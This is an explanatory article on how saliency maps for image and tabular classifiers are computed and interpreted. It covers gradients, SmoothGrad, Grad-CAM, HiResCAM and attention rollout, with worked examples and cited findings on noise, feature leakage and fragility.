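# Saliency maps for images and tabular inputs: how they are made and what they can and cannot show

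## What a saliency map is and what question it answers

A saliency map is a set of numbers meant to show how much each part of an input mattered to one output of a trained machine-learning model. For a photograph, the map has a number for every pixel, and software usually draws the numbers as a picture of the same size, bright where they are large. For a row of a table, such as one patient's laboratory results, the map has a number for every column, which can be shown in a list or bar chart. People make these maps because a modern neural network can contain millions of adjustable weights, and people cannot learn from reading the weights why the network labelled a photograph as a wolf or a patient as high-risk.

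### The model as a function

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, the input vector x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns one number for each class. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a vector of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A table row with ten numerical columns is a vector of ten numbers.

The score that a saliency map explains is usually a logit, the raw number that a network returns for a class. A logit can be any real number, and a final step called softmax turns logits into probabilities: P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k), where S_c is the logit for class c and the sum runs over all classes. A class's probability can therefore rise even when its own logit stays the same. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the first class has a probability of about 0.88, which rises to about 0.98 if the second logit falls to −2. Simonyan,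 Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, avoided probabilities for this reason when they searched for images that raise a class's output. Their saliency maps also start from the logit, as do those of Kavak and Wachinger (2026) in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*

A network computes its logits in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and passes them through a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many image networks use convolution, in which a small grid of weights, say three by three, slides across the image and is applied at every position, so the same pattern can be detected anywhere in the image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a convolution can also be written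 as a matrix multiplication. Even a large image network can therefore be written as a chain of matrix multiplications with simple non-linear functions in between.

The gradient of the score contains one slope for each input number, which is how fast the score changes when that number increases slightly and the others stay the same. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass from the output towards the input, applying the chain rule layer by layer. Engineers use it in training to find out how to adjust the weights. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and the pass continues to the input.

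### One input, one score

A saliency map gives one number to each feature, for one input and one score. A feature is whatever gets its own number, such as a pixel, a patch of pixels, or a column of a table. Changing the features, the input or the score changes the map. For example, a photograph of a cat next to a dog has one map for the "cat" score and another for the "dog" score.

Wang and colleagues point out that this definition involves d unknown numbers and only one prediction, so infinitely many lists are compatible with it. Every method therefore needs its own definition of "mattered", and much of the disagreement between methods comes from differences in these definitions.

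The term causes confusion because it has an older meaning in vision science, where a saliency map predicts where people look first. Christof Koch and Shimon Ullman proposed that the mammalian visual system contains such a map and uses it to direct attention. Video software uses predicted maps to decide which areas get more detail. These maps describe how viewers respond to an image, which can differ from how a classifier does. A red kite over a meadow will draw people's attention, but a classifier's score for "sheep" may not depend on it.

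A feature's importance over a whole dataset can differ from its importance for a single prediction. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, trained a model to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures. One of these, the epoxide, had a positive slope in almost every non-steroid compound that contained it, so more of it meant a higher predicted probability of mutation. In almost all the steroids that contained it, the slope was just below zero, which fits the established finding that steroids are immune to its effect. A ranking of features over the whole dataset would list the epoxide as harmful and miss this exception, which a saliency map for a single steroid shows.

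Simonyan and colleagues also started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels to maximize S_c(I) − λ‖I‖², where S_c(I) is the score for class c and the penalty λ‖I‖² keeps the pixel values small. The resulting image gives an impression of what the network associates with the class. It is not a saliency map, because it is not computed from a particular input, so it cannot explain why the network gave a particular photograph its label.

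### Sensitivity and contribution

A table with two columns, a and b, is enough to illustrate the most useful distinction in the subject. If the score is f = 3a − 2b, the row with a = 2 and b = 5 has a score of 6 − 10 = −4.

| Feature | Value | Sensitivity | Contribution relative to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| b | 5 | −2 | −10 |

Sensitivity is the slope of the score with respect to a feature. Here, a small increase in a raises the score by three times as much. Contribution is the part of the score's difference from its value at a reference input, or baseline, that is attributed to the feature. In this example the baseline is a = 0 and b = 0, where the score is 0. The contributions of 6 and −10 add up to −4, which is the difference between the row's score and the baseline score.

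Feature a mattered more by sensitivity and b mattered more by contribution, and both answers are valid. The slopes are useful for working out how to raise the score, while the contributions help explain why it is negative compared with a chosen baseline. If the baseline had been a = 0 and b = 5, b would have contributed nothing.

Sensitivity has units of output per unit of input, while contribution has units of output (*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, 2022). Converting a column from metres to centimetres therefore divides its sensitivity by 100 but leaves its contribution unchanged. This matters little for pixels, which all share a scale, but a great deal for a table that mixes ages with incomes.

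Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make the point with money. A linear model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The second is plainly the better place for the next dollar. But if an investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. (They call sensitivity "local" and contribution "global" attribution. Other writers use "local" for any explanation of a single prediction and "global" for a description of the model as a whole, so the words need watching.)

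In a linear model, multiplying each feature by its slope gives its exact contribution relative to zero. In a neural network, the slope changes from one input to the next, so the product only approximates the contribution. The slope and the contribution remain different quantities, however. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection that is a standard example of chaos, and compared explanations at 500 points. Plain gradients were nearly uncorrelated with the methods that weight the gradient by the input, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. Ignoring signs raised the correlations to at most 0.35. Two analysts could therefore apply these two kinds of method correctly to the same forecasts and get nearly unrelated numbers.

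A map's name is little help in telling which kind of number it contains. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) lists "sensitivity map", "saliency map" and "pixel attribution map" as labels for overlapping sets of techniques.

### From numbers to a picture

For the two-column example, a bar chart shows every value, with the bar for b reaching ten units to the left of zero and the bar for a reaching six units to the right. *MOUNTAINEER* (2024), a tool for comparing explanations of models on tabular data, also draws bars in both directions and puts the largest absolute values first. For an image, the values are shown as a heat map, often with red where a pixel raises the score and blue where it lowers it. These are the same kind of values, but nobody reads 50,176 numbers one by one. The viewer instead gets an overall impression, which depends on several decisions made after the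 values are computed.

A method that works on red, green and blue values returns three numbers per pixel, but a heat map shows only one. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value of the three, while Kavak and Wachinger add the three numbers, keeping their signs. A pixel with the numbers 4, −4 and 0 is bright under the first rule and blank under the second.

A saliency map can keep or discard the sign of each value. A map of absolute values would show a and b as two bright spots and hide the fact that they have opposite effects. Smilkov and colleagues nevertheless found that absolute gradients gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs. They explain that a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, so the sign reflects the lighting more than the ball. The sign does carry meaning for handwritten digits that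 are always white. Ancona and colleagues, by contrast, leave absolute-value maps out of their comparison because such maps hide evidence against the class. The choice also affects measurement. The benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes absolute values and rescales every map to between 0 and 1 before computing any metric, because some of its methods produce signed numbers and others only positive ones.

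A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest. If the colour scale extends to the largest gradient, the map can look almost entirely black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile. This makes the map legible but hides how extreme the top pixels were.

Scaling each map by its own maximum gives its strongest pixel the darkest colour, whatever that pixel's value. An image whose pixels hardly affected the output can then look as decisive as any other. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, a study of images of damaged barley kernels, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) drew the same explanation with four normalisations to show how much the picture depends on them. They recommend one fixed scale for a whole set of maps.

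Many saliency maps are shown as a half-transparent layer over the photograph, in the "jet" colour scheme, which runs from blue through green to red. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) notes that these colours mix with those of the photograph, and that unimportant regions stay visible and still attract the eye. An overlay also makes the photograph's outlines look like part of the map. Multiplying the map by the pixel values adds those outlines more directly, and Smilkov and colleagues warn that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can then produce an edge in the result where the original map has none.

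Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested whether the way a saliency map is drawn affects how people judge it. They gave 90 participants maps drawn as on-off masks, contour lines or heat maps, with 30 people for each style. For every image, a participant saw nine versions with different thresholds or colour limits and picked those that captured the object well. Style had no significant effect by itself, but it changed the effect of fit. As the overlap between map and object grew, approvals rose nearly twice as fast for contours and heat maps as for masks. For an image of a polar bear, one participant accepted six of the nine heat maps and another accepted three of the nine masks, although all the maps were made from the same numbers. Participants were judging plausibility, meaning whether the map looked right for the object, and had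 no way to tell whether the network had used the object.

### Early history

Baehrens and colleagues set out to explain single decisions of any classifier. By their account, only decision trees offered such explanations at the time. They explained a prediction with the gradient of the class probability at that input. If a classifier returned only labels, it had no gradient to take, so they fitted a smooth model to its decisions and used that model's gradient. They applied the method to a table of chemical data and to 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits, so it was used on both tabular and image inputs from the start.

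Simonyan and colleagues, who cite that work as a similar technique, applied the approach to a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced the probability with the logit and dropped the sign. Producing a map required one backward pass through the network and no labels beyond those used in training.

### What people ask of a map

Users often want to know where in the image the evidence lies. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps this way to locate objects, expecting the pixels with the steepest slopes to lie on the object. The definition of a gradient doesn't guarantee this, and they noted that a map might pick out only the most distinctive part. Strictly, locating the evidence requires measuring how much each pixel contributes to the output, but their maps measure how sensitive the output is to changes in each pixel.

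Other users want to know what would change the output, and gradients are well suited to showing this. Baehrens and colleagues took images of the digit two and moved them step by step along the gradient towards "eight". In several cases, the missing strokes appeared and the two became an eight. Some eights moved towards "two" never became twos. Every step used the gradient measured at the original image, which is accurate only near that image.

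The most important question is whether the model relies on a wrong cue. The standard example, which Wang and colleagues repeat, is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If a saliency map highlights the snow around a wolf, there is good reason to suspect that the classifier is using the snow. Confirming this requires ruling out that the map highlights the snow merely because the photograph has strong edges there, and then checking that the classifier's score falls when the snow is removed, in this photograph and in others.

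## Sensitivity: maps made from the gradient

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the score, drawn as a picture. It needs no baseline and no altered copies of the image, and many later methods build on it.

### From a Taylor expansion to a picture

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear score, S_c(I) = wᵀI + b, where I is the image vector and w gives each pixel value a fixed weight. A deep network is far from linear, but its first-order Taylor expansion approximates it near any one image I₀: S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + wᵀ(I − I₀), where w is now the gradient ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

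Backpropagation finds w in one pass, starting with a 1 at the chosen logit and a 0 at the others. At a convolution, it applies the same grid of weights as the forward pass, flipped. At a ReLU, it passes the slope back unchanged where the ReLU's input was positive and puts a zero elsewhere. Many networks also have max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest number in each small patch, and backpropagation sends the whole slope to that number's position. The map entry for the pixel in row i and column j is the largest absolute value among its three colour slopes, M_ij = max_k |w_ijk|, where k runs over the colours.

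The derivation covers only small changes to a pixel, not large ones such as deleting it. A feature can have a strong effect on the score but a slope near zero because the score has levelled off, which is called saturation.

Simonyan and colleagues entered their maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, in which programs had to draw a box around the object in a photograph. They took the top 5% of pixels in the map as samples of the object's colours and the bottom 30% as samples of the background's. They then used a standard segmentation program to extend the object region to pixels of similar colour, and drew the box around the largest connected piece. The error rate was 46.4%, with five guesses allowed per image. The winning entry's was 29.9%, but it was trained on the locations of objects, while the maps came from a network trained only on class labels. The 46.4% figure is hard to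 interpret as a measure of the maps, because the boxes also depended on the colour segmentation.

### Why raw maps look noisy

Gradient maps of photographs usually look grainy, with bright specks on the object and many more scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations. The network may depend on these scattered pixels, in which case the map is right, or the gradient may change so much between nearly identical images that its value at any one image means little.

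To test the second idea, they moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint to see, and recorded one pixel's slopes at each step. The network classified every image on the path correctly, but the pixel's slopes swung widely, even relative to the largest slope in the image.

ReLUs make such swings possible. For example, suppose a tiny network has two inputs, a and b, and the score S = 2·ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b). At a = 1.01 and b = 1, the score is 1.02, and the slopes are 2 for a and −1 for b. At a = 0.99 and b = 1, the score is 1.00, but the slopes are 0 for a and 1 for b. The score barely changes, but a goes from being the more important input to being irrelevant. A large network has an enormous number of these kinks, where the slopes change abruptly.

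Pooling may make these maps grainier, since it sends each gradient value back to a single position in a patch. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) cites earlier work that identifies pooling as the likely cause of poor gradient maps in convolutional networks. It also tests FORGrad, a remedy that filters fine-grained noise out of the gradient.

Another account explains the noise in terms of frequency. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient acts as a high-pass filter, amplifying rapid variation. In one dimension, for example, the slope of sin(ωx) is ω·cos(ωx), so a ripple of height 0.001 with ω = 10,000 has slopes of up to 10. According to *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), a noisy gradient reflects the network's own reliance on high-frequency information. If so, at least part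 of the noise correctly describes the network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats the question as open.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues' remedy, SmoothGrad, makes many noisy copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each and averages them:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + εᵢ), with each εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²).

Here n is the number of copies and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. They found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies hardly changed the map. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still uses similar settings, with a σ of 5% to 20% and about 50 copies.

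*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the average of signed gradients is the gradient of a smoothed score, the mean of S(x + ε) over the noise, rather than of S itself. In the tiny network at a = b = 1, about half the noisy copies have slopes of 2 for a and −1 for b, and the rest have slopes of 0 and 1, so SmoothGrad returns 1 for a and 0 for b. Software that takes absolute values before averaging would return 1 for both, which is not the gradient of the smoothed score. More noise makes the map steadier but less specific to the image.

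The noise can also push pixels outside their valid range. A black pixel already has the lowest possible value, so half of its noisy copies fall below that minimum. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the grain that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these impossible values, and puts the proportion of this added noise at up to 12.62%. A popular variant squares the gradients before averaging them. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* proves that this variant's attributions can contradict each other when the settings change.

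The original evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. Smilkov and colleagues looked at 200 random images and found its maps more coherent than plain gradient maps, most clearly when the object stood against a uniform background. This is evidence that the maps look plausible, and they acknowledged that they had no ground truth to measure against.

Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, kept the averaging but differentiated the score with respect to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. Each coefficient describes a pattern at one place and one scale. For a photograph of an elephant, the resulting map separates fine skin texture from the outlines of the trunk and ears, which a pixel map would merge into one bright patch.

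### Adding the same function to every logit

Suppose we add the same function g(x) to every logit of a trained classifier. The probability of class c becomes exp(S_c + g) / Σ exp(S_k + g). The factor exp(g) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and all probabilities stay the same for every image. But the gradient of the class c logit changes from ∇S_c to ∇S_c + ∇g.

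In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) used this fact to object to gradient maps. The function g can be anything. If g is 100 times the brightness of the top-left pixel, the map for every class gains a bright spot in that corner, although the corner has no more influence on the classifier's decisions than before.

This can matter even when nobody has tampered with the network, because the usual training loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities and so doesn't determine the part that all logits share. But that part may be small in ordinary networks, and Srinivas and Fleuret ask why gradient maps look sensible if they could look like anything.

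They suggest that a logit also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class. Formally, they read exp(S_c(x)) as an unnormalised probability density over images, so the gradient points towards more typical images. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training some networks to match the real distribution of images better and one to match it worse. For each network, they replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients with the image's mean value and measured the remaining accuracy. Maps from the better-matched networks were better at identifying pixels that the network did not need.

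They then used all the maps to choose pixels for the same ordinary network. Maps from the better-matched networks did better than the ordinary network's own. A map can therefore do well on such a test by showing what objects look like, even if it comes from a different model.

Differentiating a quantity that g can't change avoids the problem of the logit shift. One such quantity is the log-probability, whose gradient is ∇log P_c = ∇S_c − Σ P_k ∇S_k. Adding g to every logit adds ∇g to the first term and subtracts it again in the second, because the probabilities sum to one. Srinivas and Fleuret prove this invariance for the training loss, which is −log P_c. The difference between two logits, S_a − S_b, is also unchanged because g cancels.

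With two classes, ∇log P₁ = (1 − P₁)(∇S₁ − ∇S₂), so the slopes almost vanish when the network is confident in class 1. With logits of 10 and 0, the factor 1 − P₁ is about 0.00005. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise from training can swamp such small slopes. In the two-class case, however, the factor is the same for every pixel, so rescaling the map removes it. Using a logit difference avoids the problem but requires choosing a rival class. The map then shows what made the network prefer "wolf" to "husky", and a comparison with "sheep" could look different.

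A deeper difficulty, which Srinivas and Fleuret point out, is that adding a low, rapid ripple to the loss barely changes its value but greatly changes its slopes. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives an exact version of this argument. Real photographs fill only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel arrays, so a function with fixed values on that surface can have any slopes in the directions that lead off it.

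For example, if a and b are equal in every row of the two-column table that occurs, the scores f = 3a − 2b and f = a give identical results, but the slopes are 3 and −2 for the first model and 1 and 0 for the second. Using log-probabilities or logit differences doesn't help, because the two models agree on those as well.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where they can. The logit shift alone is a weaker reason than it seems, because using a log-probability or a logit difference removes it. The argument about slopes off the data applies to every gradient map, because each one includes the network's response to changes that no real image would contain. A viewer can't tell which bright pixels come from those changes.

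### Digits in known places

These arguments concern what gradients could look like. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) examined the gradients that ordinary training produces, using images in which the researchers had chosen where to put the evidence.

Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset consists of two square blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains the same pattern of lines in every image, so it carries no information about the class. Each block is equally likely to be on top. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the null block left almost every prediction unchanged, so they relied on the digit.

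The gradient maps of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues suspected this happened because the digit's position varied between images, so they built a second dataset with the digit always on top. Ordinary networks trained on those images had maps that highlighted the digit but not the null block. Shah and colleagues call the original effect feature leakage, in which the map for one image also marks places where the evidence lies in other images.

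They also proved a version of it for a simplified dataset and a very wide network with one hidden layer. The signal sits in one of several possible blocks. The gradient has the same size in all of them, whichever one holds the signal, and is zero in blocks that never hold a signal. In a small experiment with ten inputs, five of which could carry the signal, an ordinary network of this type gave equal weight to all five.

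The maps are right as measures of sensitivity, because drawing part of a digit in the null block might well change the score. Shah and colleagues concede that the behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but a user who wants to know which part of this image led to the prediction would wrongly conclude that the null block mattered. The same leakage occurred with SmoothGrad at three noise levels and with four other attribution methods.

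Adversarial training on BlockMNIST produced networks whose maps marked only the digit. In this procedure, the computer alters each training image, within a small limit, to raise the network's error as much as possible, and the network learns from the altered image.

For real photographs, nobody knows in advance where the evidence is, so Shah and colleagues used an indirect measure called DiffROAR. They kept only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients in each image, blacked out the rest, trained a new network on the masked images and recorded its accuracy. They did the same with the k% of pixels with the smallest gradients and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. A useful map should give a positive difference.

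For ResNets, a common type of convolutional network, ordinary training gave a negative difference on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were the better guide to the class. Adversarially trained ResNets had positive differences. Three other architectures on CIFAR-10 had differences of about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points at k = 20% with ordinary training, and roughly 15 with adversarial training. But a simple network trained in the ordinary way on photographs of house numbers had a positive difference at every k below 100%.

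DiffROAR assumes that the new network learns to use the same features as the old one, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge this assumption as its main weakness. The BlockMNIST result is the stronger evidence because it doesn't need that assumption, though it comes from artificial images in which the digit can appear in only two places.

### Fragility and curvature

In the tiny network, a change of 0.02 in one input replaced the whole map. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for such changes in photographs. For each of 512 ImageNet images that a network classified correctly, a program searched for the alteration that changed the map most without changing the predicted class. It could change each pixel value by at most 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. In one image, the alteration moved the map's focus from a trailer truck to the cloud above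 it.

Even moving each pixel value up or down by 8 at random changed the maps enough that the original and new ones shared, on average, fewer than 30% of their 1,000 brightest pixels. That figure overstates the change a viewer would notice, because the random changes, unlike the deliberate ones, left the overall shape of the maps largely intact.

This is possible because the score is curved. For a small change δ to the input, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score. A linear model has H = 0, so its map never changes. For the simplest curved score, S = q(wᵀx), Ghorbani and colleagues show that the relative change in each slope is wᵀδ · q″/q′. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, wᵀδ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

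That sum grows with the number of inputs. If the weights are equal in size and their squares add up to 1, the sum is √d for d inputs, which is about 3 for a table row with ten columns and about 388 for a photograph with 150,528 values. Many changes that are each too small to see can therefore add up in a photograph. Consistent with this, Ghorbani and colleagues found the small images of CIFAR-10 harder to attack than those of ImageNet.

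Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. For one photograph, they produced a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". Their program minimised ‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖², where x′ is the altered version of image x, h is its map, hᵗ is the target map and g is the network's output. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output close to its original value. They tested six explanation methods on the image network VGG-16, with 100 random images for each. The maps closely resembled their targets, every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

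They explain the result using the surface formed by all images with the same score. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, just as the steepest path up a hill is perpendicular to the contour lines on a map. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it keeps the score constant but greatly changes the gradient's direction. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature is infinite.

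Smoothing the kinks should therefore make maps steadier. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced each ReLU with the smooth function softplus, (1/β)·log(1 + exp(βx)), and proved that the largest possible change in the map's direction is proportional to β. With β around 1, the maps of the manipulated images returned to the originals. They also proved that, for a one-layer network, using softplus is equivalent to SmoothGrad with unlimited copies and a particular bell-shaped noise. Softplus needs only one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one per copy.

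The replacement is used only to compute the map, so the steadier map describes a smoother network than the one that makes the predictions. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the unsmoothed maps are correct both before and after an attack, because each gives the true slopes at its own image. The network itself is fragile, and a user who sees only the smoothed map would not find this out.

### Training a smoother network

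Making the network itself smoother avoids that mismatch. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. The table gives the results for plain gradient maps. Sparsity is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the map's total, and instability is higher when maps change more for a given change in the logits.

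| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy (%) | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| | Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy (%) | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
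| | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three datasets, but by this measure it also made them less stable. Blurring recovered some of the stability, though only 0.01 on CIFAR-10, and the maps were never as stable as those from the ordinary network. In a study, 65 people rated the maps from the blurred networks as more sufficient and trustworthy, which is again a measure of plausibility.

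This approach is hard to recommend as a general fix because the network with the blur layer is much less accurate. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, it misclassifies a third of the images, while the ordinary network misclassifies fewer than 4%. Someone who has to explain an existing network can't use this method, because the clearer map would belong to a different, less accurate model.

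## Maps from inner layers and from altered backward passes

Two families of methods produce cleaner maps than the plain gradient from the same network. One stops the backward pass at an inner layer, where the network has already combined pixels into larger patterns. The other continues to the pixels but changes the rules of backpropagation. Some of these maps look convincing but hardly change when computed for a different class.

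### Grad-CAM

A convolutional layer returns a stack of small grids called channels, one for each pattern its filters detect. A large number in a cell means the pattern is strongly present in that part of the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer, whose channels respond to complex patterns such as parts of objects and still record where they are. The fully connected layers that follow in many networks lose this spatial information.

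Backpropagation from the logit S_c of the chosen class to this layer gives a slope for every cell of every channel. The weight of channel k is the average of its slopes, α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij, where A^k_ij is the number in row i and column j of the channel and Z is the number of cells in the channel. The map is ReLU(Σ α_k A^k), the weighted sum of the channels with negative totals set to zero. Interpolation then enlarges the map to the size of the photograph.

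Here is the calculation for a layer with two channels of two by two cells and the score "cat":

| Cell | Channel 1 value | Channel 1 slope | Channel 2 value | Channel 2 slope | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Top right | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | 3 | −2 | −3 | 0 |

The average slopes are 1 for the first channel and −1 for the second, so each weighted sum is the first channel's value minus the second's. The map marks the top left strongly and the top right weakly.

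For the score "dog", the channel values stay the same but the slopes change. If the weights become −1 and 1, the four sums are −4, −1, 0 and 3, and only the bottom right remains. The map is therefore class-specific. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues obtained a separate map for each animal, which marked only that animal.

They apply the final ReLU to keep only the evidence in favour of the class. Without it, their maps sometimes covered more than the intended object. But the ReLU also hides evidence against the class. In the table, the bottom right lowers the weighted total by 3, yet after the ReLU it looks the same as the empty bottom left.

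The map is coarse because it has only one number per grid cell. In VGG-16 the last convolutional grid is 14 by 14, so 196 numbers cover 50,176 pixels, and the smooth transitions in the enlarged picture come from interpolation. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) argues that an object needs to cover about four cells before the map's peak can reliably land on it. In its tests on brain scans and photographs, adding a finer layer helped with smaller targets, and the benefit disappeared at a target size somewhere between 3.3 and 4.5 cells.

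Coarse maps can still locate objects better than pixel gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues used both kinds of map to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs, using VGG-16 and allowing one guess per image. The error rate was 56.5% with Grad-CAM and 61.1% with gradients. Much of each figure comes from classification errors rather than the maps, since VGG-16 misclassified 30.4% of the images.

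### What the averaging loses

Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only for networks that average each channel over all its cells and then apply one linear layer. In such a network, every cell of a channel has the same slope, so averaging the slopes loses no information. In other networks, the slopes differ from cell to cell, and the average can have the opposite sign to some cells' slopes.

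Draelos and Carin (2020) therefore leave out the averaging in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own slope and then adds up the channels. For the "cat" example, this gives 12, −2, 0 and −6. Grad-CAM marked the top right as weak evidence for a cat, but HiResCAM marks it as evidence against one.

Suppose one fully connected layer turns these eight values into the logit. The slopes are then that layer's weights, and the products are the terms the network adds up. Here they sum to 4, which is the logit apart from a constant. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM has this property for any convolutional network that ends in a single fully connected layer, if the user applies it to the last convolutional layer. But the guarantee applies to cells, and a cell's value depends on a much wider area of the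 photograph than the square under it, so the map doesn't establish which pixels mattered.

The correction also makes no difference for many common networks. Standard ResNets and DenseNets average each channel before the final layer, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map for them. Neither method has a guarantee for VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers. To compare the two methods on photographs, Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging. They report a distance of exactly zero between HiResCAM's maps and the locations the network used, but this is guaranteed because they define those locations by the same products that HiResCAM uses.

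In a comparison of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, 42 crowd workers saw both maps for 250 pairs of an image and a class, without knowing which was which. For most of the 20 classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly more with the objects' true outlines (for the ResNet variant, 31.8% against 29.1%). Grad-CAM therefore looked more plausible, even though it follows the network's arithmetic less closely. This could mislead someone reading chest scans. For two lung findings, HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall.

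Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose a method between Grad-CAM, which keeps none of the variation in slope between cells, and HiResCAM, which keeps all of it. Their method keeps only the strongest patterns in the slopes. They divided the share of each map's total that fell inside a brain tumour by the tumour's share of the image. Using a single layer, this ratio was 1.65 for Grad-CAM, 2.02 for HiResCAM and 2.19 for their method, even though only HiResCAM reproduces the slopes exactly.

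### Attention maps from vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional channels in its main layers. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each one into a vector called a token, and adds a classification token that belongs to no patch. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) describes how the tokens mix. In every layer, each token receives a weighted sum of vectors computed from all the tokens. The weights are softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where Q and K are learned linear transformations of the tokens and d is the length of the transformed vectors. Each token's weights are positive and add up to 1. A layer computes several such sets of weights in parallel, called heads. After the last layer, a linear classifier turns the classification token into logits.

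The simplest map shows the attention weights that the classification token gives to the patches in the last layer, averaged over the heads. By that layer, each token contains information from many other patches, so a large weight on a token doesn't mean that the patch at its position mattered.

Attention rollout, proposed by Abnar and Zuidema, tracks how attention mixes information between tokens across all the layers. Each layer also carries every token's old vector forward, so rollout replaces each attention matrix A with ½A + ½I, where I is the identity matrix, and multiplies the resulting matrices together. Suppose a network has two layers and two patches, p and q. In the second layer, the classification token gives p a weight of 0.8 and q a weight of 0.2. In the first layer, p's token gives q a weight of 0.9 and itself 0.1, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. The last-layer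 map gives p four times the weight of q, but rollout gives q the higher value, with 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 for p and 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.28 for q.

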